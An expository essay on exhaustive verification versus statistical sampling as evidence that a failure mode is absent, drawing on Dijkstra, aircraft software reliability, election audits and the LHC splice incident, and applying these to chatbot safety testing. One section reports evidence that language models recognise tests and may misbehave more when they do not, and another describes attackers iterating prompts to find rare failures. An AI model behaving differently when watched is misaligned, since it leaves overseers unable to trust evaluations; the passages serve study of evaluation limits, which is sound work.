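# Exhaustive Verification and Sampling as Ways to Certify That an AI System Lacks a Failure Mode

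## What does it mean to certify that a failure mode is absent?

Certification is the process in which a manufacturer shows an authority, before a product goes into use, that it meets a set of requirements. Aircraft and cars go through it, and Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that AI systems should go through something similar. Some requirements are that the product must not go wrong in a specified way, called a failure mode. Examples include an overheating joint in a machine and a harmful answer from a chatbot.

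Two methods can provide evidence that a failure mode is absent. Exhaustive verification checks every member of a stated, finite set of components, inputs or states. Sampling checks some members of a set and uses statistics to infer the condition of the rest. An inspector divides a system into components for checking. A component may be a bolt, a line of a program or a single number inside a neural network, so each use of the word needs an explanation of which parts it covers.

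Factories have long used sampling because testing every item was often impossible. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Test-firing every bullet would have left none to ship, but without any testing, duds might have been discovered only in battle. The inspector therefore tests a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. According to NIST, this method suits cases where the test destroys the item, or where inspecting everything would cost too much or take too long. Inspectors use it to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, so an accepted batch may still contain duds.

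### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 10,000 questions and gets no harmful answers. The weakest claim she can make is that no failure occurred in the test. This claim covers only those 10,000 answers, so it remains true even if the chatbot's next answer is harmful.

She may want to claim more, such as that harmful answers are rarer than one in a thousand. This claim covers questions nobody has asked yet, so she needs an assumption that links them to the questions she tested, usually that she drew her questions at random from the same pool users will draw from. She also has to state a confidence level, because her sample could miss failures by chance. If the test produced no failures, she would quote the zero-failure bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with that result at the stated confidence. For an open-ended pool of questions, the bound shrinks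 as the test grows but never reaches zero.

The most ambitious claim is that no question in a stated set can produce a harmful answer, including questions the tester never tried. Huang and colleagues distinguish Boolean guarantees from statistical ones. A method with a Boolean guarantee either affirms that a property holds or returns a counterexample, and a mathematical proof must back the result. A statistical guarantee attaches an error tolerance to the claim, and they treat it as the fallback when a proof is hard to get. Formal verification aims for a Boolean guarantee by proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set.

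One harmful answer refutes the claim that none is possible, but a claim about the rate of harmful answers can still be true. For example, one failure in a million questions is consistent with a rate of "fewer than one in a thousand". Which claim a buyer needs depends on how much harm a single failure can do. A low rate is enough for spelling mistakes, but it is less reassuring for answers that help someone build a weapon, because a chatbot that fails once in a million questions will fail about a thousand times if it receives a billion.

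### Dijkstra's remark and its exception

Software engineers know the gap between these claims through a remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". People usually quote the line alone, but in the original it is the corollary of a more exact argument about a piece of hardware.

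Dijkstra's university owned a computer with a circuit for multiplying two whole numbers of 27 binary digits each. He asked how anyone could know that the circuit worked. Each factor can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 million billion. The set is finite, but trying every multiplication at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. In a lecture text, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed 2^14 multiplications a second and calculated 30,000 years.

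Dijkstra gave two reasons why every possible multiplication matters, even though the machine will perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime. Nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to perform, and programmers write "the product of a and b" without knowing what a and b will be, which is safe only if the circuit multiplies every pair correctly. Anyone who builds on the circuit without checking each use therefore relies on a claim about the whole set.

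Sampling cannot meet that demand if the tester treats the circuit as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs. A feasible sample covers a negligible share of the 2^54 pairs and can miss whole classes of critical cases. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), Dijkstra dismissed random sampling as hopelessly inadequate. That is fair if the goal is a correct multiplier, but too harsh if the goal is to bound how often a randomly chosen multiplication goes wrong, since a random sample can provide that bound.

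The same text criticizes a double standard. Mathematicians accept that a single counterexample refutes a conjecture, but a programmer whose program fails will protest that it was only a very special case. That protest is somewhat reasonable if the claim was about failure rates, because a special case may be rare, but it is no defense of a claim that no failure is possible.

Dijkstra himself gave an exception to his "never" when he said that a tester can establish that a black box is correct by trying all possible inputs. He rejected this method for the multiplier because it would take too long. With factors of 8 binary digits, though, there are only 65,536 pairs, and a machine of the speed he assumed could test them all in four seconds. If every product were correct, and the circuit could be relied on to give the same output for the same input, the test would have shown that this smaller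 multiplier never produces a wrong product.

Hillel Wayne's newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes two ways that testing can still show the absence of bugs when the full set of inputs is too large to test or infinite. A tester can narrow the claim, for example to dates within 10,000 years of today, and test every input the narrower claim covers. Or she can sort the inputs into classes, prove that if the program handles one member of a class correctly it handles them all correctly, and then test one member of each. The second method requires looking inside the program, and it is close to what Dijkstra recommended. Because testing a black box was hopeless at that scale, he wanted programmers to use a program's internal structure to reason about the cases they had not tried, and he hoped that good structure would eventually reduce the number of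 necessary tests to zero.

Wayne also points out that a proof shows that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. His example is a small function that returns the element just before a given item in a list, or the last element if the item comes first. His specification failed on a list where the same value appeared both before the item and at the end, even though the function returned the answer he wanted. That specification was only a few lines about lists, and a specification of "harmful answer" has to cover much more.

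### Exhaustive over which set?

A test is exhaustive only with respect to a particular set. Testing every date within 10,000 years of today, for example, covers all of those dates but no later ones. For the multiplier, the obvious set was the pairs of factors. An AI system has at least four candidates: its inputs, its weights, its internal features and the items in its training data. Understanding these requires a rough idea of how a neural network runs and how developers train it.

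A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant of its own, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The most common rule leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is called the neuron's activation.

Huang and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and two outputs. All its bias terms are zero. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the sums in the first layer are 1, −2 and 1. Negative sums become 0, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. Multiplying these by the nine weights that lead to the next layer gives sums of 3, −2 and 8, so the activations there are 3, 0 and 8. Each output neuron computes a weighted sum of those three numbers, and the network assigns the input the label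 whose neuron has the larger sum. Changing the input changes the activations but not the weights.

An algorithm, rather than a person, sets a network's weights during training. The network processes examples, and whenever its output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes the stages for large models. Developers first collect and filter the data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine it on narrower datasets or by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. People then use the model, a phase called inference. Developers often train it further after that, so a certificate for one set of weights may not apply to the product a few months later.

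The inputs are whatever a user or another program can feed into the system. For a chatbot, they include every text up to the maximum length it accepts. A tester who checks over inputs observes the failure mode directly, by running the system and looking at the answer.

The weights are a finite list of numbers that the developer stores in a file. Anyone with the file can read each number exactly.

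A feature is a property that the network represents internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an image model whose early layers detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. Features form during training without anyone designing them, so a model does not come with a list of them. With such a list, an inspector could search for features that represent deceit or poison recipes.

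Training items are the individual texts, images or recordings the model learned from. Developers already filter them to remove some harmful content and examples of dangerous knowledge. A failure mode may originate in a few of them.

None of these four sets covers a whole deployed product. The *Report* distinguishes a model from a system, which may add input and output filters, web access, and software that lets the model plan and act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, says that an evaluation can fail because testers assess components separately when the behaviour that matters comes from their combination.

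### When a reading settles the matter

A complete list of components is of little use unless checking each one helps establish whether the failure mode is present. Fuses easily meet this condition. A fuse contains a metal element that melts and breaks the circuit when the current is too high, and the failure mode here is a fuse that has already blown. *Checking Fuses with a Meter*, a training text for electricians, describes taking the fuse out of the circuit and measuring its resistance. A reading of zero ohms means that the metal is intact. The electrician doesn't need to know anything about the other fuses, the wiring or the building. Such a component is individually measurable, meaning that measuring it alone settles whether it can cause the failure mode.

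Even checking a fuse requires the right measurement. If an electrician tests a blown fuse without removing it from the circuit, the meter may pick up the resistance of the surrounding circuit, and the fuse may seem good. Some fuse holders have a lamp that lights up when the fuse blows, but a dark lamp is weak evidence that the fuse is good, because the lamp itself may be broken. Whether every fuse can be checked also depends on the failure mode. A reading of zero ohms doesn't show that the fuse will melt at the current printed on it, since a steel nail would give much the same reading. Testing for that means overloading the fuse, which destroys it, so the inspector can test only a sample, as with bullets.

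Suppose the failure mode is that a book contains a lie. The book has a finite number of letters, and a proofreader can read every one correctly. Changing a single letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "the brake is now safe" becomes "the brake is not safe". But a letter is not individually measurable for this failure mode, because examining it by itself can't reveal a lie. Whether the sentence is a lie also depends on the letters around it, the state of the brake and what the writer believed.

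Safety engineers make this point more generally. *System safety engineering* (2014), a post about the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, quotes her statement that "safety is a system property, not a component property". She argues that technical failures seldom come from one broken part and usually involve several incidents and unintended interactions among parts. This is persuasive as a general rule about accidents, but it does not rule out checking components for a narrower failure mode, as the fuse shows. An inspector therefore has to ask whether each failure mode can arise from a single part.

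Someone also has to name a failure mode before its absence can be certified. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate, and in traditional engineering it starts from a full list of hazards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes such a list as infeasible for AI, because some capabilities and risks are discovered only in testing that resembles deployment. A certificate that one failure mode is absent would not cover the unlisted ones. Even that certificate is hard to obtain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described the tests of the time as not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

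For an AI system's inputs, weights, features and training items, we need to know whether anyone can list and check every member of each set. We also need to know whether checking a member settles whether the system can fail in the specified way, as it does for the fuse but not for the letter. If either answer is no, we need to ask how strong a claim the available evidence can still support.

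## What does a test sample without failures prove?

A test without failures is evidence against a high failure rate, and the evidence is stronger the less likely that result would be if the rate were high. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one question in a hundred, and a tester draws questions at random. The chance that 100 answers in a row are harmless is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so 100 harmless answers would be only weak evidence of a lower rate. The chance of 300 in a row is just under 5%, so a tester who gets 300 harmless answers has fairly good grounds for saying that the rate is below one in a hundred.

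### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails on a fraction p of trials and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials. One example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. Researchers want to know whether an additional treatment protects hearing. If seven patients receive it and all keep their hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with this treatment is below 31%. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but the rate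 could still be more than one in four, and Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on such evidence.

For larger samples, the 95% bound is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. Aslam, Popa and Rivest put this more intuitively in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*. If you test enough items to find three bad ones on average, you will find at least one about 95% of the time.

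The tester from the previous section, who asked 10,000 questions and got no harmful answers, can therefore claim a rate below about one in 3,300. This supports her claim of "rarer than one in a thousand", which needed only 2,995 clean answers. If she wanted 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule would become 4.6, and her bound would rise to about one in 2,200.

Suppose a developer runs 3 million queries without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one in a million, so the chatbot could still fail about 1,000 times if it answers a billion queries. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish the two cases with 95% confidence. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion queries, the developer would need 3 billion test queries without a failure, three times as many as the chatbot will answer in use.

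The bound is easily mistaken for an estimate of the failure rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how this can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. With no false alarms in those results, the rule of three put the false-alarm rate at no more than about one in 4,300. If her parents had treated this bound as the actual rate, they would have calculated a chance of less than 2% that she had the disorder. The paper's best estimate of the rate, one in 14,000, gives a chance of more than 5%, because a positive result is more likely to be correct when false alarms are rarer.

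Drug regulation has a milder form of the problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours using the rule of three to assign a frequency to certain side effects that did not appear in the trials. This can make the side effects look more common than they are.

### Sampling from a finite set

A batch of parts is finite, unlike an open-ended pool of questions, so an inspector who never checks the same part twice will eventually check them all. Suppose d parts are defective and she checks a fraction f of the batch, chosen at random. Each defect escapes her with probability 1 − f, and the chance that all d escape is about (1 − f)^d. This slightly overstates the risk, because each defect among the unchecked parts leaves one fewer place there for the next.

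If an inspector checks a tenth of a batch that has 100 defective parts, she will miss them all about three times in 100,000. With ten defective parts, she will miss them all 35% of the time, and with only one, she will miss it 90% of the time.

Aslam and colleagues wanted a sample-size formula that election officials could use on a pocket calculator. For a batch of N parts, d of them defective, the formula at 95% confidence is (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/d)), rounded up. The table applies the formula to 10,170 parts, the number of electrical joints in a machine whose inspection the next section describes.

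| Defective parts among 10,170 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Share of all parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 299 | 3% |
| 10 | 2,632 | 26% |
| 2 | 7,896 | 78% |
| 1 | 9,662 | 95% |

Sampling needs few checks to detect common defects. It saves almost no work when there is only one defect, since 95% confidence requires checking 95% of the parts. The size of the batch hardly matters if the defective share stays the same. Aslam and colleagues compare this to well-mixed sand with a few black grains, where a handful is as informative about a beach as about a bucket. But if the inspector is concerned about a fixed number of defects, the number of checks must grow in proportion to the batch.

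Election audits can rely on samples because officials mainly want to rule out fraud large enough to change the winner. Aslam and colleagues concede that finding out whether any fraud occurred at all would mean checking every precinct. But suppose a candidate wins by 1% in a county with 400 equally large precincts, and a cheat would not dare to alter more than a fifth of the votes in any one of them. To change the winner, he would have had to tamper with at least ten precincts, and a random audit of 103 would probably include at least one of them.

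Vets rely on a similar argument. LibreTexts' *Sampling to Detect Disease* explains that proving a herd of 5,000 pigs free of a certain nasal disease would mean examining nearly every pig. But infectious diseases spread, so a herd with one sick animal usually has several. If a vet knows that an infected herd of 1,000 would contain at least ten sick pigs, finding none in a random sample of 258 gives 95% confidence that the herd is free of the disease. An inspector has no such minimum to rely on when a single bad joint can make a machine fail.

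All of these figures assume that the check never passes a defective component. AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* (2012) includes a correction for the miss rate, which is the probability that the check does pass one. With a 10% miss rate, even checking the whole batch once finds a lone defect only 90% of the time.

### Why testing cannot certify life-critical software

Engineers ran into the limits of failure-free tests when computers took over aircraft controls. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They don't consider this excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical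 systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and running 10,000 copies side by side until one failed would take 114 years. Either test would produce only one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Using the zero-failure bound would require three times as many hours, without any failures.

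Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only about 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so their testers can't save time this way.

To shorten testing, engineers could fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. On the fitted line, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where increasing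 total testing time nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold.

Another shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In the best-known experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the failures were independent.

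A feasible test also cannot establish that failures are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, engineers could test for a hundred years, probably see no joint failure, and still underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. The same caution applies to a chatbot with a filter on its answers. If the chatbot produces a harmful answer once in a thousand questions and the filter misses one harmful answer in a thousand, the combined rate is one in a million only if the harmful answers that get past the chatbot's training are no harder than average for the filter to spot.

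Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli using a different kind of statistics, Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian observer starts with a prior, meaning a set of beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it as results come in. If the prior is the one Littlewood and Strigini chose to represent ignorance, then after any period without failure, the observer should give the system a 50:50 chance of running for the same length of time again before it fails. Even odds of lasting a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without failure.

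Littlewood and Strigini's argument is about how much can be learned from failure-free operation, and better mathematics can't remove that limit. A system may still be safe even if testing can't show it. They mention American telephone switches that reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year for a long time, which they say engineers could only know after years of use.

### Can prior evidence replace tests?

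People usually know something about a new product before they test it, and that knowledge can reduce the number of tests they need. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before an X-ray. None of its first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. An analyst who expects the new agent to be roughly similar, and who is 95% sure beforehand that it is no more than five times as risky, gets a bound of 0.11%. The rule of three would require about 2,700 patients without a reaction to give the same bound.

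The weakness of this method is that the result depends heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues also tried a family of priors that statisticians use to express no particular opinion. With the same 167 patients, the bounds ranged from 1.8% down to almost zero. In most problems the data soon outweigh such differences between priors, but a test with no failures contains too little information to do so.

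Littlewood and Strigini show how much a conclusion must rely on prior belief when the reliability target is strict. In their example, an engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. She must already have believed before the test that the chance was 46%, so the test raises her estimate by only four percentage points.

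Confidence could come from the way the product was made. If a company has used the same method on ten earlier products and all ten succeeded, that gives some reason to trust the eleventh, but not enough for an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target, far too high for an airliner. Even this figure is generous, because it assumes that someone has verified the ten earlier successes and that the new product is similar to the old ones. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

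Engineers can also gain confidence in a physical structure by overloading it, since a bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load. Software has no such safety margin, because its failures come from specific combinations of events rather than from exceeding some measurable level of stress.

Nearly twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that their basic message still held. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim about software was believable. They thought the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. They observed that good design practice is mainly evidence that a program may contain no faults, which is a different claim from a low failure rate. Using such evidence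 requires knowing how often the practices succeed. They complained that nobody was recording even simple facts, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

This leaves chatbot developers in a worse position than aircraft engineers. Nobody designs a neural network's behaviour line by line, so developers can't cite a simple design as evidence. If a developer's earlier chatbots all turned out to give some harmful answers, that record is evidence about the development process, and it suggests that the new chatbot will give some too.

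### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

Unlike the engineers of 1993, developers of language models can run millions of queries cheaply. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had already made very long simulated tests possible. When tests are plentiful, whether the bound is meaningful depends mostly on whether its assumptions hold.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. A tester who draws every question at random from the whole pool meets this condition, however unevenly the failures are spread. A test set written for the purpose may not meet it. Suppose 10,000 test questions consist of 100 questions, each worded 100 ways, and the chatbot treats all the wordings of a question alike. The tester has then run only 100 independent trials, and her bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

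Butler and Finelli assumed that the probability of failure per input stays constant. They noted that if it changes over time, testers need even more tests because they must estimate it separately for each moment. A chatbot's answer depends on what came earlier in the conversation, so 10,000 harmless first answers are weak evidence about the fiftieth answer.

The tester also needs a way to decide whether each answer is harmful, and with thousands of answers she will probably use another program. If that program misses a fifth of harmful answers at random, the bound rises by only a quarter. But if it always misses one kind of harm, such as dangerous instructions in a language it handles badly, she will learn nothing about that kind however many tests she runs.

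If a test reveals a failure, the developer will usually want to fix it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that another long run without failures seems to be the only way to be confident that it hasn't. For a language model, the repair often means further training, which changes the weights, so the earlier failure-free results no longer apply to the current model.

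#### Are the test questions like the real ones?

A bound applies only to the pool that the tester sampled. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no single reliability, because the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. In an example from LibreTexts, vets who inspect pigs at the slaughterhouse may see little of a deadly disease because the pigs that caught it died on the farm.

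A mismatch between the test pool and actual use can make the bound wrong by a large factor. If one query in a million in the test pool concerns a particular poison, a test with 3 million queries would contain about three of these. Three harmless answers would only show, at 95% confidence, that the chatbot fails on fewer than 63% of such queries. If users ask about the poison once in every thousand queries, a billion queries will include a million about it. Up to 630,000 failures would then be compatible with the test, although the original bound suggested at most 1,000.

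Developers can reduce this risk by drawing test questions from the records of an earlier chatbot, but users find new things to do with a new model.

#### Is anyone looking for the failure?

Election audits show that random sampling can detect cheating even when the cheater tries to avoid it. Aslam and colleagues assume an adversary who tampers with as few precincts as he can. Officials choose their sample at random after he has acted, so he can't know which precincts to leave alone.

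With a chatbot, the developer tests first and the attacker chooses his questions afterwards. He has no reason to draw them from the pool that the tester used. If he gets a near miss, he can adjust his wording and try again, so a failure that occurs once in a million ordinary queries may take him far fewer than a million attempts to find. He can then repeat or publish the wording that worked, so a question that was almost absent from the test can become common in use. The zero-failure bound therefore gives no protection against a determined attacker, however large the test was, because he needs only one failure to exist and a sample can't rule that out.

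#### Does the model behave the same way in tests?

A language model receives a test as text. If test questions differ recognisably from real ones, the model's answers can depend on that difference, whereas a fuse responds to a given current in the same way whether or not it is being tested.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 indicate that models often recognise tests. In some experiments, researchers show a model records from both tests and real use and ask which are which. The leading models of 2025 did clearly better than chance, though not as well as people. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often include how frequently a model remarks, in its answer or its written reasoning, that it is probably being tested. The rates range from a small percentage of test conversations to a large share, depending on the model and on how contrived the situation is. They may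 understate how often models recognise tests, since a model could do so without writing about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment.

Test recognition undermines the bound only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in one of the company's 2025 models, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. The effect was moderate, so most of the model's good behaviour did not seem to depend on recognising the test.

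Even partial recognition can weaken the bound, though. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten test questions and never fails on those, but never mistakes a real question for a test. Then only 300,000 of 3 million failure-free tests are informative about its behaviour in use. The bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, which over a billion queries allows 10,000 failures instead of 1,000. If the model recognises every test, running more of the same kind provides no information about its behaviour in use. Testers can make recognition harder by using real conversations as test material. But requests for help with a weapon are rare in ordinary use, so testers usually have to invent situations to check for the failures that matter most, and invented situations are easier to recognise.

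## When does measuring every component prove absence?

An inspector who measures every component no longer has to make inferences about the ones she skipped. But a clean set of measurements shows that a failure mode is absent only under five conditions:

- The inventory is complete, so no component that could cause the failure is missing from her list.
- The failure arises from a defect in a single component.
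- A measurement that leaves the component intact separates good from bad, with a known miss rate.
- The pass threshold is justified, meaning there is good reason to think that every component that passes is safe.
- The component doesn't change afterwards, or the inspector measures it again.

An electrician looking for blown fuses meets the first four conditions if she has a full list of the fuses and removes and tests each one. The last condition is harder to meet, because a fuse can blow a minute after she puts it back.

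### Defects that survive the check

Suppose a machine has N components, each defective with probability q, and the check passes a defective component with probability m. If the inspector repairs every defect she finds, about N × q × m defects will remain.

The 10,170 electrical joints in the earlier example belong to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at the physics laboratory CERN, near Geneva. *Ultrasound Diagnostics of the Superconducting Cable Connections Between the Main Ring Magnets* (Caspers, Kroyer and colleagues) reports that ultrasound tests of 1,170 newly soldered joints in 2007 led to one rejection, which gives a rough value for q of 0.1%. If a check of all 10,170 joints had a miss rate of 1%, the expected number of surviving defects would be 10,170 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.1, so there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one bad joint remained.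 If the inspector had checked only a random half of the joints, about five bad ones would remain.

So an exhaustive check with an imperfect instrument still gives a statistical result, though a much stronger one than a sample gives. The result is no more reliable than the estimate of q. One rejection in 1,170 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a defect rate of 0.4%, which would raise the expected number of survivors to 0.4.

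Checking everything twice would cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.01% if the misses were independent. But some misses happen because the instrument cannot detect a certain kind of defect. For that kind, the miss rate m is 1, so repeating the check doesn't help. CERN faced both situations in the same set of joints.

### The joint that failed in 2008

The LHC's magnets steer and focus beams of particles. Superconducting cables connect them in series and carry up to 13,000 amperes. Below a critical temperature, these cables have no electrical resistance and so produce no heat. Liquid helium keeps them below it, at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. Where two magnets meet, technicians overlapped the cable ends by 12 centimetres and soldered them inside a copper casing. The solder adds about 0.3 nanoohms (billionths of an ohm) of resistance in a good joint.

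The copper carries almost no current in normal operation. It is there in case the cable warms up and stops superconducting. If that happens, the current flows through the copper while the operators' protection system brings the current down, which can take minutes because the magnets store so much energy.

In June 2008, Bertinelli, Bozzini and colleagues described in *The Quality Control of the LHC Continuous Cryostat Interconnections* how CERN had checked the work. Machines recorded each soldering operation, technicians tested sample joints, and the contractor looked at every finished joint before insulating it. But up to 60–70% of the recorded soldering and welding data had gone missing, and CERN used ultrasound only for about the last 15% of the joints. Bertinelli and colleagues thought that experience so far suggested the compromise between cost and results was correct.

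On 19 September 2008, while engineers were testing one sector of the LHC ring at rising currents, a joint with a resistance of about 200 nanoohms overheated and broke open. At the 8,700 amperes then flowing, that resistance produces about 15 watts of heat, nearly 700 times as much as a good joint would produce. An electric arc formed across the break, helium burst out, and the pressure pushed magnets off their supports. According to CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008), 53 magnets had to be removed from the tunnel. The accident destroyed the joint, so its exact defect can only be guessed at, although technicians could reproduce similar defects in the laboratory by departing far from the soldering procedure.

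### Measuring all the joints

CERN needed to know whether any other joint was like the one that failed. It first looked for heat. *Methods to Detect Faulty Splices in the Superconducting Magnet System* (Bailey, Bellesia and colleagues) describes how engineers held the current steady for an hour and measured how fast the helium warmed up. This method could detect an extra 40 nanoohms of resistance in a stretch of the machine with more than a hundred joints. It found two bad joints, of about 100 and 50 nanoohms, both inside magnets. CERN noted that both magnets had reached full performance when tested individually and again when the complete sectors were tested. Running the magnets at full current had therefore not revealed defects that direct measurement found.

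In 2009 CERN installed a permanent system that measures the voltage across 2,048 segments of the circuits. A segment contains several joints, from two up to 32, so the system can't read a single joint. It can still put a limit on each one, because resistances in series add up and none can be negative. Charifoulline, Dahlerup-Petersen and colleagues, in *Splice Resistance Measurements in the LHC Main Superconducting Magnet Circuits*, assume that all the excess in a segment comes from one joint:

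highest possible joint resistance = segment resistance − (n − 1) × average joint resistance

Here n is the number of joints in the segment. If three joints together measure 1.5 nanoohms, and an average joint has 0.3, the worst of the three has at most about 0.9.

The campaign covered all 10,170 joints between magnets. Koratzinos, Bertinelli and colleagues reported in *High-Current Bus Splice Resistances and Implications for the Operating Energy* that none exceeded 3 nanoohms. After two more years of readings, Charifoulline and colleagues put the highest value at 3.3 nanoohms. The maximum allowable resistance at 13,000 amperes was about 20 nanoohms, and the joint that failed had ten times that. The formula assumes that the other joints in a segment are average. But even if they had no resistance, these results would allow at most about 13 nanoohms in a single joint of the longest segments.

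This is a strong case for absence because the measurement had a wide margin for error. The typical error was about 0.1 nanoohms, so random error was very unlikely to make a 20-nanoohm joint look like a 3-nanoohm one. A broken measuring channel would probably have been noticed too, because a segment of two or three good joints should read about 0.6 or 0.9 nanoohms, not zero. *Resistance of splices in the LHC Main Superconducting Magnet Circuits* (Charifoulline, Bednarek and colleagues, 2017) reports that technicians later opened 15 segments because of their high readings and found at least one joint with a significant defect in each. This confirms that high readings were real, but it doesn't directly measure how often a bad joint gets a low reading. The evidence on that comes from the physics of the circuit.

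The inventory needed some care because the same circuits contain other joints. About 14,000 are inside the magnets, where a separate protection system diverts the current within a second if something goes wrong. Another 136 are in the boxes that feed current into the magnets. Perin, Atieh and colleagues report in *Consolidation of the 13 A Splices in the Electrical Feedboxes* that CERN measured these 136 as well and found the same average of 0.3 nanoohms.

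A low resistance also doesn't guarantee that a joint will stay good. Caspers and colleagues made a test joint without the extra solder that technicians were supposed to add. Its resistance was about 0.3 nanoohms, well within the LHC's acceptance limit of 0.6, but it had very little mechanical strength. Such a joint would pass the electrical check and might come apart later. The 2009 measurements could therefore clear the joints only as they were that year, and clearing them for later years depends on monitoring. Over two years and about 500 operating cycles, the monitoring system found no significant deterioration. By 2017 it had detected one segment with a resistance of about 8 nanoohms, which rose when the current exceeded 5,000 amperes. CERN judged that segment safe and kept watching it.

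Together, the measurements and the monitoring ruled out a repeat of the original fault, in which the contact between two cables is so poor that the joint overheats at its working current.

### Gaps in the copper

The joint that failed in 2008 probably had a second defect, poor contact between its cable and the surrounding copper, so when the cable stopped superconducting, the current had no easy way around it. A review in February 2009 identified this combination of defects as a potential danger elsewhere in the machine, according to *Measurements of the Resistance of Main Circuit Busbar Segments at the LHC* (Koratzinos, Bertinelli and colleagues, 2010).

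A joint can have excellent contact between its cables but a gap in its copper. It will work normally until something, such as heat from a nearby magnet, stops the cable from superconducting. The current must then cross the gap through the cable, which now has a far higher resistance than copper. The cable heats up, its resistance rises further, and it may melt before the current dies away.

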